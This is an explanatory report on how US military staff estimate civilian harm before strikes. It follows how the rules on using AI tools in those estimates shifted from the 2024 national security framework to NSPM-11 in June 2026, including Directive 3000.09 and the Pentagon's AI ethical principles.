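# Rules on AI in estimating civilian harm before military strikes

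## How civilian harm is estimated before a strike

Before a planned air, missile or artillery strike, military staff prepare a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of what the weapon will damage besides its target and how many civilians it may kill or injure. Commanders use it to decide whether to change the weapon or the timing, to find out whether someone more senior must approve the strike, and to help judge whether the attack would be lawful. The United States has had a written method for making these estimates for well over a decade. According to the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026), schools in Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands and a NATO centre in Britain teach the method from the same American courseware. Software has done some of the arithmetic for years. AI tools now supply other parts of the estimate, and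 the rules on them are new and unsettled. The clearest American rule lasted from October 2024 to June 2026.

### Terms and roles

The fullest public description of the American method is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), Instruction 3160.01B. This edition is no longer in force, so it is a much less reliable guide to the current approval rules than to the method's basic logic.

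That text defines collateral damage as unintended or incidental harm to people or things that were not lawful targets at the time. The collateral damage estimate is the forecast of such harm, and the casualty estimate is the part that gives a number of civilians. That number includes both dead and injured, so an estimate of seven is not a forecast of seven deaths. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, an independent assessment, uses the looser term "civilian harm" for any damage, injury or death from military operations that hurts civilian populations, buildings or infrastructure. This includes much that no pre-strike worksheet is designed to count.

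A noncombatant is someone who may not be targeted, which here mainly means a civilian. The instruction reserves the word for medics, chaplains, prisoners and the wounded, so it tends to use the phrase "civilian or noncombatant". Kinetic action is the use of physical force, such as a bomb or missile strike. A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends a military decision but does not itself release a weapon. One example is the Pentagon's Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine. Defense Daily reported that it absorbed an earlier estimation program and automated more of the process.

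Several people contribute to each estimate. Intelligence analysts find the target, establish what it is, and describe the buildings around it, including who is usually inside and when (the "pattern of life"). A weapons specialist proposes a munition and a way of using it. The estimate analyst uses this information to work through the method. A military lawyer advises, and the commander decides. The estimate analyst confirms that someone else has identified the target, but is not primarily responsible for identifying it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reworded the first question of the method in 2015 to make this clear.

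Estimate analysts qualify by passing a five-day course at the Joint Targeting School. They must score at least 80 per cent on both a practical and a written examination, and a student who fails either must repeat the course. An hour-long lesson on automated tools follows the examinations and does not count towards qualification. A new analyst has therefore shown that they can carry out the method, but not that they can notice when a program has carried it out badly.

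### The law behind the estimate

Three rules in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the law of armed conflict, bear on the estimate. The rule of distinction allows attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality, in Article 51, forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule of precaution, in Article 57, requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and to call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Diakonia, a Swedish organisation that publishes guides to this law, notes that the duty of precaution is also Rule 15 in the Red Cross study of customary law, which binds states whether or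 not they have joined a treaty.

The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, so the treaty does not bind it as a party. It still accepts the three ideas, in its own wording. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that the law of war requires all feasible precautions and that expected civilian harm must not be excessive in relation to the military gain. They define feasible precautions as those that are practicable given the information reasonably available at the time, taking into account humanitarian and military considerations. The standard depends on what the staff could have known, so a reviewer needs a record of the information they had as well as of what the strike did. The Joint Chiefs also state that the method neither adds to nor reduces a commander's legal duties. Whether a unit followed the method therefore does not settle whether it complied with the law.

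A casualty estimate is only one input to the proportionality test, though it is easily mistaken for the test itself. Chatham House (2018), a London policy institute, describes three steps: identifying the reasonably foreseeable harm that the attack would cause, giving that harm a weight, and balancing it against the weight of the expected military advantage. The estimate helps with the first step, but it does not include the weight of the harm or any information about the advantage. Seven expected casualties may be excessive if the target is a shed with two broken trucks in it, but may not be if the shed holds rockets that a crew is about to fire.

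The first step, estimating civilian harm, covers damage to homes as well as casualties. Chatham House also includes disease and damage to the natural environment, and finds no reason in principle to exclude mental harm, though it is hard to measure. More precise estimates would not remove personal judgment from the next step, weighing that harm against military advantage. Former servicemembers writing in Just Security concede that how people strike this balance "inevitably reflects their perspective".

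Military doctrine mostly agrees, but mainly out of concern that a high estimate might restrict commanders. France's joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), presents the estimate as a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that neither analysts nor commanders should take the values for ground truth, and add that the method should not be the sole reason for not striking a lawful target. By the same reasoning, a low estimate does not make a strike lawful. An estimate in a strike file is evidence of a precaution, but a reviewer has to look elsewhere in the file for the proportionality judgment.

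### The method, level by level

The American method consists of five questions. Has someone positively identified the target? Are there civilians, protected sites or dangerous materials within the area the weapon would affect? Could a different weapon, or a different use of the same one, avoid harming them and still achieve the strike's purpose? If not, how many civilian casualties should the commander expect? Is that number excessive, or does someone more senior have to decide?

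The five "levels" let analysts answer these questions with no more work than the case needs. At each of the first four, the analyst marks out a hazard area around the target and looks for civilian objects inside it. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analysis can normally stop. If there are some, the estimate is "high" and the analyst moves to the next level, where a narrower choice of weapon or tighter conditions on its use shrink the area. Each restriction that protects a neighbouring house may also make the attack harder to carry out, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe a three-way trade-off among risks to civilians, the mission and friendly forces.

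**Level 1** is the initial analysis, which the Joint Chiefs describe as the most important and complex step. The analyst confirms that the target has been positively identified and is valid under the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when forces may fire. If either condition is not met, the process stops. The analyst then checks whether the place also serves civilians. A power station that supplies both an army and a town is "dual-use" and always requires a full casualty analysis, in which everyone inside counts as a civilian unless intelligence supports something more specific. Finally, the analyst marks out the widest hazard area in the process, large enough for almost any conventional weapon in the American inventory, and identifies what stands in it.

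As part of that work, the analyst checks the no-strike list, a database of hospitals, schools, places of worship and other protected sites that each regional command maintains. The analyst must also search current imagery for protected sites missing from the list. The imagery should be less than 90 days old, or 180 if the commander grants a waiver because intelligence shows no sign of change. Buildings of any size count unless nobody could live in them. Finally, the analyst looks for chemical plants, dams and similar hazards, whose effects specialist agencies must model separately.

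**Level 2** assumes a precision-guided weapon without specifying which one. **Level 3** considers a particular weapon and how it will detonate. **Level 4** considers how neighbouring buildings are built, and assumes that civilians are indoors, where walls give them some protection. People the analyst knows to be outdoors, such as in a cemetery or a tent camp, are included in the casualty analysis instead.

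A "low" result at these levels still leaves some risk. At the first three, it means less than a 10 per cent chance that fragments or another main effect of the weapon would seriously wound an unprotected person standing outside the hazard area. At Level 4, it means less than 1 per cent structural damage to nearby buildings. The Joint Chiefs of Staff admit that nobody had characterised the effects of debris thrown by the blast, although troops had seen it become a significant danger.

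**Level 5** is the casualty analysis, for targets that no restriction could bring down to "low", and for some others, such as dual-use sites. For each building still in the hazard area, the analyst calculates:

casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The affected floor area is the size of the building multiplied by the share of it inside the hazard area, which the analyst estimates to the nearest 5 per cent. The number of people comes from regional tables produced by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a government research centre. The tables give typical densities for each kind of building by day, by night and during occasional events. If someone on the ground has a better figure, the analyst uses that. The casualty factor is the fraction of those people likely to become casualties. It is either 1.0, for a building that reaches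 into the inner part of the hazard area, or 0.25, for one that only the outer part touches. The analyst adds up the results and rounds up to a whole number.

The estimate also depends on who counts as a civilian. Under the American position, people who willingly act as human shields are taking part in hostilities and are not counted. People whom the enemy forces or tricks into being shields are counted, as are those whose status is unknown.

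The Joint Chiefs of Staff forbid staff to present the estimate as a precise casualty count. They require the analyst to tell the commander the assumptions behind it and to keep them in the electronic target folder. That list is probably more useful to a later reviewer than the number.

### Who approves, and what became of the cut-off value

In the 2015 text, approval depended on the noncombatant casualty cut-off value, a threshold that political leaders or senior commanders set for a campaign, usually in its rules of engagement. If the casualty estimate was at or below this value by day, by night or both, the result was "5 Low", and the strike could go ahead at those times without further referral on casualty grounds. If every version of the estimate was above it, the result was "5 High", and the decision went to the Secretary of Defense or the President unless they had delegated it. BuzzFeed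 News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* described a system like this in the Syria campaign, where strikes that put more civilians at risk needed higher-level approval. Officials had no clear-cut way to set the cut-off value.

The cut-off value grew out of an argument among Americans over a proposed drone strike. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel who headed a Predator drone cell in 2001, told Defense Daily that a drone had the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in view on the first day of the Afghan war, but a lawyer at headquarters in Florida stopped the strike because nobody could prove that the four people around him were bodyguards. Some months later Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, held a conference to agree on figures in advance. With a limit of six, a commander who faced four possible civilians could proceed without that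 debate. On this account, the cut-off value was introduced at least as much to permit strikes as to protect civilians.

The limit was 30 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration. It is less clear how firmly the limit bound anyone. Gersten recalled waking General Lloyd Austin, then the head of Central Command, to ask for a value of 15, and said Austin told him every time to do what he thought best. This is one officer's memory, but if it is typical, sending the decision up the chain of command changed little.

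People who wanted to keep the cut-off value argued that it forced a conversation, a case Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch made to Defense Daily. Chris Woods of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, said that civilian harm falls when senior leaders set a low value. He called the evidence strong but gave no figures. The retired general David Deptula objected that a limit of zero goes far beyond what international law requires and gives an enemy time to commit more atrocities. Gersten objected that a preset number cannot allow for the confusion and speed of combat. Pentagon spokesman Mike Howard said that the military stopped using cut-off values in 2018 because it had not found them "to be either effective or useful".

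Edition 3160.01C, which followed the 2015 text, removed the value from the method. The current edition, 3160.01E of 31 July 2024, does not appear to be public, nor does any later statement on whether the value has returned in some form. The orders for a particular operation, which are normally secret, could also set a limit. The five levels plainly survive, since the Joint Targeting School teaches each as a separate lesson in 2026. It gives the casualty analysis three hours, more than any other.

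Drawing on more than a dozen current and former national security personnel, Allam (2026) reported in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration had lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force. In 2025 the administration also ended a Pentagon programme that had called for deeper planning before attacks, including real-time mapping of where civilians were. The 2015 approval levels may therefore not apply to a 2026 strike, and a reviewer needs the orders for that operation to see which levels did.

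### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. An armed group keeps weapons in a storehouse at the edge of a town. Intelligence analysts have identified the building, and only fighters use it. Two houses stand nearby, each with 2,000 square feet of floor, and House A is closer to the storehouse than House B. For homes of this kind, the regional table gives one person per 1,000 square feet by day and four by night, so each house is estimated to hold two people by day and eight at night. The analyst has tried other weapons and aiming points, but three-quarters of House A and half of House B still lie in the hazard area. The casualty factor is 1.0 for House A, which extends into the inner part of that area, and 0.25 for House B, which lies only in the outer part.

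| | House A | House B | Both houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| People inside by day | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| People inside by night | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Share of the house affected | 75% | 50% | |
| Casualty factor | 1.0 | 0.25 | |
| Casualties by day | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.75, rounded up to 2 |
| Casualties by night | 6 | 1 | 7 |

The casualty estimate is 2 by day and 7 by night. Suppose the campaign's cut-off value is 5. Under the 2015 rules, the analyst would report "5 Low" with the restriction "day attack only", and the casualty estimate would not require approval from a higher authority.

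An error in the occupancy figure matters more for House A than for House B. If a displaced family of eight has moved into House A, so that 16 people sleep there, the night estimate should be 13, not 7. If the same family had moved into House B, it should be 8. The formula multiplies its inputs, so each extra person in House A adds 0.75 to the total and each extra person in House B adds 0.125, a sixfold difference. Someone with an hour to check an estimate, or the software that filled in the occupancy figures, should spend most of it on House A.

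An error in the daytime figure is more serious. Suppose a woman in House A looks after her neighbours' children, so the house holds 16 people on a weekday morning instead of two. The day estimate should then be 13. The analyst has therefore recommended the more dangerous of the two hours, and because both estimates are over the cut-off, the decision belonged with the Secretary of Defense. Nothing in the paperwork would look odd, because the table gives two people by day for any house of that kind.

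Marc Garlasco, who worked on American targeting in Iraq in 2003, told Defense Daily that his team relied on historical census figures so old that the models "had a built-in bias". Even a correct figure can become wrong between the time the analyst enters it and the time the aircraft arrives. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call estimates perishable and concede that there is no precise way to predict who will be present.

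### What the method leaves out

Some of the omissions are deliberate, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff list them. The method does not count people whose presence nobody can predict with reasonable certainty, such as drivers on a road or someone walking down the street. It does count crowds that analysts can foresee from intelligence, such as those at a football match or a parade. It assumes that the weapon will work as designed. It also ignores secondary explosions, in which a strike sets off ammunition or fuel at the target, because analysts cannot measure or predict them consistently. This last exclusion is serious in the example because the target is a weapons store. If its contents blew up, they might destroy both houses, but the daytime casualty estimate would still be 2.

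On 17 March 2017, an American aircraft dropped one bomb on two snipers on the second floor of a building in the al-Jadidah neighbourhood of Mosul. According to the Pentagon's investigation, as Defense Daily reported it, the bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for the previous two days. The officer who approved the strike did not know that civilians were inside, and the investigating general concluded that he would have refused if he had known. An estimate that leaves out secondary explosions and starts from the wrong number of occupants cannot predict such a result, even if the analyst calculates carefully.

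These exclusions do not apply in law, which covers harm that was reasonably foreseeable. An explosion in a known ammunition store is foreseeable even when nobody can quantify it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff seem to accept this, since they tell commanders to stay aware of the extra risk. Any evidence that a commander did so will be in the record of the decision, not in the worksheet.

Some attacks go ahead without a worksheet. The method is not required for direct-fire weapons, such as tank guns and many aircraft cannon and rockets, though the legal rules still apply to them in full. When time is short, a forward observer or an aircrew may make a "field" estimate, which is usually spoken. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe this as a degraded mode with a greater chance of error, and ask that someone write the estimate down for later review.

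The largest gap is in identifying the target, which happens before any calculation. In a footnote, the Joint Chiefs of Staff report that, based on past operations, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. The casualty formula cannot correct for this, even with better data on how many people are in neighbouring buildings, because it does not count people inside a purely military target, who are recorded as fighters. If the storehouse is really a bakery with 20 people at work, the daytime estimate is still 2.

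## Which US executive rules apply, and what changed in June 2026

On 24 October 2024, the White House issued a rule written specifically for AI in damage and casualty estimates. It rescinded the rule on 5 June 2026, so a reviewer first needs to know the date of the estimate. Using an untested AI tool to count the people in House A would have broken that rule in March 2026, but a reviewer who objected to the same use in July 2026 would have had to argue from general duties.

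| Date of the estimate | White House rule on AI in the estimate | Pentagon policies alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Before 24 October 2024 | None specific to estimates | AI ethical principles (2020); Directive 3000.09, for weapons; civilian harm instruction (from December 2023) |
| 24 October 2024 to 4 June 2026 | 2024 framework: rigorous testing and trained oversight, both compulsory | The same |
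| From 5 June 2026 | NSPM-11: general duties to test AI and obey the law, with no public clause on estimates | The same, unless a newer edition has replaced them |

The law of armed conflict applied throughout. The White House rules are a president's instructions to his own departments, and each document has a clause that says no one else can enforce it in court. The family in House A therefore cannot sue over a breach, though inspectors, commanders and Congress can act on one.

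The 2024 rule almost certainly did not lapse in January 2025, since the White House still thought it necessary to rescind the parent memorandum in June 2026. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) could suggest otherwise, because it describes a January 2025 executive order as directing officials to end all the Biden administration's measures to regulate advanced AI models. Only unit records can show whether units kept applying the rule between those dates.

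### Whom the 2024 framework covered

The rule was part of the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). The framework carried out section 4.2 of the *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), known as NSM-25, which President Biden issued the same day. The framework bound the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies, the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, State, the Treasury and Commerce, and any other covered agency that used AI in a "national security system". This is roughly a government computer system used for intelligence, commanding forces, weapons or another military mission. A tool for estimating civilian harm at a military headquarters would normally be part of such a system.

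The framework covered new and existing AI, including AI that someone else, such as a hired company, developed or used on the government's behalf. Whether it applied therefore depended on when staff used the tool, regardless of when the Pentagon bought it. The rule applied only to the AI function, not to the whole system around it. If a targeting program had one AI feature that counted people in drone video, the agency had to meet the conditions for that feature, but not for the ordinary arithmetic that turned the count into a casualty estimate. The framework did not cover trials under controlled conditions, so a tool's poor performance in a trial was not a breach. It also did not cover evaluations that an agency made only to decide whether to buy a product.

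### The clause on estimates

The sixth of the framework's nine prohibitions on AI use barred agencies from using AI to determine "collateral damage and casualty estimations, including identifying the presence of noncombatants" before kinetic action unless they met two conditions. The system had to be rigorously tested and assured within its well-defined uses and throughout its life, and trained personnel responsible for such estimates had to oversee it with appropriate judgment and care.

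Although this entry appears in a list of prohibitions, it allowed an agency that met both conditions to use AI to make the estimate. Several other entries work in the same way. Agencies could issue a report based solely on AI outputs if the report carried a sufficient warning, and could use AI to infer someone's emotional state for a lawful and justified reason, such as supporting the health of consenting staff. The entry on nuclear weapons had no such exception. Agencies could not use AI to remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision. Because the list prohibited AI estimates by default, an agency with no test records could not defend itself by saying that nobody had shown the tool to be faulty.

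The wording is somewhat ambiguous. Read literally, a ban on acting "without" one thing "and" another might apply only when both are missing. That would allow an untested tool as long as a trained analyst watched it, which the White House almost certainly didn't intend. The sensible reading is that omitting either one was a breach.

"Determine" is harder to interpret. It might cover only software that produces the final number, but the added phrase about identifying noncombatants suggests a wider meaning. That meaning would cover a tool that counts people in House A, even if an analyst then applies the formula by hand. The wording probably doesn't cover a tool that only judges whether the walls are brick or timber, although its answer could change the estimate.

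The list also opens by prohibiting the use of AI "with the intent or purpose" of doing the things on it. This wording fits the estimate clause badly, because nobody sets out to make an untested estimate. The clause makes more sense if the intent applies only to making the estimate, and the two conditions are questions of fact. Even then, a unit that did not know its software contained an AI feature could have argued that it had no such intent.

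The clause did not cover misidentification of the target, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff blame for most collateral damage incidents. If AI had labelled the bakery a weapons store, the clause would have required testing and oversight of any AI count of civilians nearby, but not of the label itself. Elsewhere the framework required extra safeguards for AI that classified an individual as a known or suspected terrorist, but it had no equivalent entry for AI that classified buildings.

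### Whether an estimate was also high-impact AI

The framework's second category, high-impact AI, covered AI whose output was a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to human rights or safety, among other things. Agencies could use such AI if they followed minimum practices on testing, training and supervision. The White House listed activities that agencies had to presume were high-impact. The list did not include damage estimates, but it was expressly incomplete, and agencies had to check every existing or planned use against the definition.

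An AI-made casualty estimate fits that definition well. In the invented example, the daytime figure determined whether the strike needed the Secretary of Defense's approval. An output that determines who must approve a strike is surely a principal basis for the decision. The definition fits less well when the tool supplies one minor input among many, or when the commander relied on an independent estimate.

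The better reading is that an AI-made casualty estimate normally had to satisfy both sets of rules. The White House may have meant to regulate estimates only through the list of prohibited uses, but the two lists overlap elsewhere. Both include decisions on immigration status and intelligence analysis that AI alone produces.

The answer affects which records should exist. Agencies had 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to begin following the minimum practices, but the estimate clause had no grace period. They also had to send the president's national security adviser a yearly inventory of their high-impact AI, listing the purpose and risks of each use and how they were managing those risks. If an estimation tool is missing from the inventory, a reviewer should ask for the agency's reasons for deciding that it was not high-impact. The agency may have good reasons, or it may not have checked.

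### Waivers and reports

An agency's chief AI officer could waive one or more of the minimum practices for a particular AI application, for up to a year at a time. The officer had to consult the agency's civil liberties and privacy officers, or other relevant officials, and could not delegate the power to waive. The officer also had to find in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system in that setting, that following the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, or would unacceptably impede critical operations or gravely damage national security.

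This waiver power did not cover the list of prohibited uses. A chief AI officer could therefore waive, for example, a tool's independent evaluation, but not the rigorous testing and trained oversight required by the estimate clause. A waiver in the file for a 2025 strike does not excuse an agency's failure to meet those two conditions.

The officer had to tell agency leaders about a waiver immediately, and the head of the department and the national security adviser within three days. The officer had to keep a central record of waivers, reassess each one if the conditions of use changed significantly, and review them all every year. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies each only had to publish an annual total of waivers and the number still active, which would not show whether any of them concerned casualty estimates. For a reviewer with access, the inventory and the central record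 are far more useful than those totals.

Agencies also had to have a way for staff to report misuse of AI and a process for investigating it. Any such reports and the framework's test records remain relevant after the framework ended. A test that an agency completed properly in 2025 is still evidence about the version of the tool it tested.

### How NSPM-11 ended the framework

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), dated 5 June 2026, "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance" (section 3(f)). The rescission took effect immediately, but most of the documents meant to replace the old guidance were not due for another three or four months.

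NSPM-11 does not name the framework or define "associated guidance", but the term very likely covers the framework. The framework's opening describes it as fulfilling the requirements of NSM-25, the White House issued the two together, and it is hard to see what else the term would include. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, also treats the framework as gone in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). There is a weak argument that the framework survives, because it was a separate document with its own procedure for amendments and a president who wanted to abolish it would have named it.

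It is less clear whether lower-level guidance also ended. NSM-25 required department heads to issue guidance to their own components, and a command may have written the two conditions into its local procedures. Those procedures might count as "associated guidance" and have ended on the same day. But section 3(e) of NSPM-11 requires agencies to update their policies after the new guidance arrives, which suggests that existing policies continue until someone changes them. A reviewer of a strike after 5 June should therefore find out whether the unit had its own written rule on AI estimates and whether anyone withdrew it, because a standing order that nobody cancelled is a much stronger basis than an argument about the framework.

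### What NSPM-11 requires instead

The memorandum has four "pillars": adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. The first two concern adopting AI quickly and getting it from many suppliers. The other two contain the remaining safeguards.

Under the assurance pillar, agencies must ensure that all the AI they adopt is designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and operates within the law and government policy. They must also apply rigorous measures, including testing, to assure qualities such as "integrity" and "reliability". These requirements cover more systems than the old estimate clause did, because they apply to all AI in national security, but they are less specific. The White House defines reliability as performing "as required", so the protection depends on what the agency required. For example, a people-counting tool would fail if it missed people indoors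 more often than its specification allowed, but the same tool could pass if the specification covered only speed and uptime.

The assurance pillar also bars suppliers from materially changing an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The White House aimed this at companies that might switch off or restrict their products. It could also help reviewers, because the approval records should show which version of a tool was in use on the day of a strike.

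The accountability pillar is narrower than its name suggests. It forbids using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and requires respect for the rights and privacy of American citizens. Under it, commanders and agency heads "remain responsible and accountable" for meeting "these obligations". On a plain reading, those are the obligations just listed, which have little to do with people living near a target abroad. The pillar is therefore a poor source to cite for commanders' responsibility for strikes, which comes from the law of war and military law.

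The memorandum has no clause on damage or casualty estimates, or on reports produced by AI alone. It mentions civilian harm only in the opening section, where the White House writes that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians" but places no duty on anyone.

### What was due, and what has appeared

Part of NSPM-11 lists documents that other officials are to write. Counting from 5 June, the 90-day deadline was 3 September 2026 and the 120-day deadline was 3 October. The memorandum refers to the Secretary of Defense as the "Secretary of War". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since an executive order of September 2025.

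| What the White House ordered | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revised Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons | 3 September | No public version found |
| Policy for governing AI in national security systems | 3 September | Publication unconfirmed |
| Classified annex | 3 September | Secret by design |
| Standard methods for testing and evaluating AI | 3 October | Publication unconfirmed; some or all may stay secret |
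| Strategy for AI risk management and assurance | 3 October | Publication unconfirmed |
| AI training curriculum for national security staff | 3 October | Publication unconfirmed |
| Updates to agencies' own policies | After the new guidance; no fixed date | Varies by agency |

The governance policy is the most likely place for a new rule on estimates of civilian harm. It must include implementation and reporting requirements, and should match the rules for civilian government systems where appropriate. The policy could restore something like the two conditions, or it could leave out estimates, since the White House did not ask for a rule on them.

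The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had until October to send their test methods to two White House officials, who would review them before any publication, "where appropriate". The absence of a public document in December therefore does not prove that they were late. Even if they were, the framework stayed rescinded, because NSPM-11 did not make its rescission depend on the replacements.

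No public clause of NSPM-11 governs AI in casualty estimates, but a clause in its secret annex might. A reviewer with the necessary clearance should ask for the annex before reporting that no White House rule applied to a strike after early September.

### Pentagon policies that survive on their own authority

Four policies predate NSM-25 and do not depend on it, so its rescission did not remove them. They could still change, because section 3(e) requires agencies to bring all their relevant policies into line with NSPM-11.

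**The AI ethical principles** are the closest substitute for the lost clause. The Secretary of Defense adopted them in a memorandum of 21 February 2020, and the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) repeats them in full. The department's AI must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Under "reliable", each AI capability must have explicit, well-defined uses and undergo "testing and assurance within those defined uses across their entire life cycles". Under "responsible", personnel must exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

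These are almost exactly the words of the estimate clause. The clause seems to take two of the five principles and apply them to casualty estimates, adding that the testing must be rigorous and that the overseers must be trained and responsible for the estimate. A reviewer can therefore still cite a Pentagon text after June 2026 when asking for test records and a named human overseer. But under the framework, an agency that had not met the conditions could not use the tool, whereas the principles describe how the department will behave and do not specify what happens if it does not. The principles also bind only the Pentagon, while the framework also covered intelligence agencies outside it that made their own estimates.

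Nothing in NSPM-11 cancels the principles, and the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI were still being used to assess its projects in the autumn. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. According to officials, the department was building AI weapons and projects that did not always adhere closely to its own guidelines. The projects the auditors surveyed included target recognition. The report is decent evidence that the guidelines still exist, but their existence does not prove that anyone followed them.

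**The civilian harm instruction**, DoDI 3000.17, dates from December 2023. It assigns duties for reducing and responding to civilian harm, whatever technology the forces use, so a change in AI policy does not affect it directly. Its current standing is less certain than that of the others. The administration did not cancel the instruction by ending the planning programme that Allam described, but it may have left nobody to carry it out. The Pentagon's Directives Division publishes unclassified directives and instructions on its website, where a reviewer should check which edition, if any, was in force on the day of the strike.

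**Legal reviews** come in two kinds. The first is a military lawyer's advice on a particular strike, which rests on the law of war and does not depend on any AI policy. The second is a review of a weapon when the military buys or modifies it. Two standing Department of Defense directives require this review, one on acquisition and one on the department's law of war programme. Directive 3000.09 requires it for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and the review must address whether the weapon is consistent with all applicable law. A program that only estimates casualties may never have had such a review, because it may not count as a weapon.

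### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The same difficulty affects all of **Directive 3000.09**. The current edition took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced one from 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets by itself. A semi-autonomous system is meant to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Both kinds must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and both must be tested realistically.

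The strictest procedure applies to autonomous weapons. With a few exceptions, such as some systems that defend bases against incoming attacks, three senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before forces use it. At the first stage, they check, among other things, that the design and the plan for using the weapon account for risks to "non-targets". The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need, but this power does not cover the separate section on testing.

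The Department of Defense directive expressly excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". A decision-support system for casualty estimates will usually fall within that exclusion, because it informs a decision and releases nothing. Whether the directive applies depends on where the software runs, even though a miscount would put the families in the two houses in much the same danger in each case. An AI model that recognises people in video is part of a weapon system, and so is covered, if it runs inside a missile that breaks off its attack when civilians appear. The same model is probably not covered if it runs on a server at headquarters and supplies the number of people in House A. If it runs on an unarmed surveillance drone, it is not covered because of a different exclusion.

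The 2024 framework left AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09 and covered other national security AI, including estimation tools. The White House rescinded the framework, but the directive's scope did not expand to include those tools.

Several commentators want the revised directive to close the gap. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) points out that AI in the Iran war was already automating or advising on steps before and after forces aim and fire a weapon. Definitions built around the weapon handle these steps poorly, and it is unclear how they would classify AI agents that propose courses of action to a commander. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and proposes treating targeting software as a weapon system in its own right. That would probably cover software that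 selects targets, but it might not cover a tool that only estimates the harm around a target someone else has chosen, unless the new definition named it.

Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon in a letter that month how the new directive would prevent friendly-fire incidents, including those arising from targeting recommendations as well as from weapons (Gallego, 2026). His question was about American troops, but a faulty targeting recommendation could also kill civilians. He also doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) first reported the letter. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that he had still received no reply some days later.

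Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment, but it does not require a human operator to be "in the loop", and it expressly provides for weapons that engage targets without further human intervention. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that, under the directive, an operator has always been "in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. A reviewer should not cite that remark as a requirement, especially for estimation software, which the directive does not cover. The official also stated a sound principle, that responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command.

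### Continuity or removal

*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments by two former officials, who disagree about how much changed in June 2026. Michael Horowitz, who had worked on the 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09, found "more continuity than change on actual AI policy". In his view, both presidents' memorandums rest on the idea that humans in the chain of command must be responsible for how forces use AI. He thought an update to the directive was due anyway. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, saw an attempt to require both speed and safeguards, with systems that agencies test before use, monitor in use and can cut off if they go wrong.

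EPIC's reading is close to the opposite. It notes that the framework prohibited certain uses, identified others for extra scrutiny and set minimum practices, and that NSPM-11 has nothing comparable. It accuses the White House of paying lip service to rights while giving agencies little idea of how to protect them. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) also describes a decisive shift, from putting governance first to putting speed of adoption first. The White House's own *Fact Sheet* (2026) does not suggest continuity either, calling NSM-25 an outdated document that "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates".

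Much of this disagreement comes from comparing the documents at different levels of detail. Horowitz is right that both contain the broad commitments to testing and human responsibility, but EPIC is right that the detailed duties are gone, and the detail was the important part for casualty estimates. Before June 2026, a reviewer could point to one sentence that named the task, the tests and the people who had to oversee it. Now the reviewer has to assemble a similar argument from a general testing duty, a set of principles from 2020 and the law of war. EPIC's criticism may become outdated, since the governance policy could restore some of the detail. The criticism also focused mainly on the rights of people in the United States and did not discuss casualty estimates.

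Klare sees NSPM-11 more favourably, as a cautious turn, because he compares it with the Trump administration's 2025 statements, which called for dismantling regulatory barriers. Its testing duty does look like a restraint compared with those statements, but it is a looser one than the 2024 framework.

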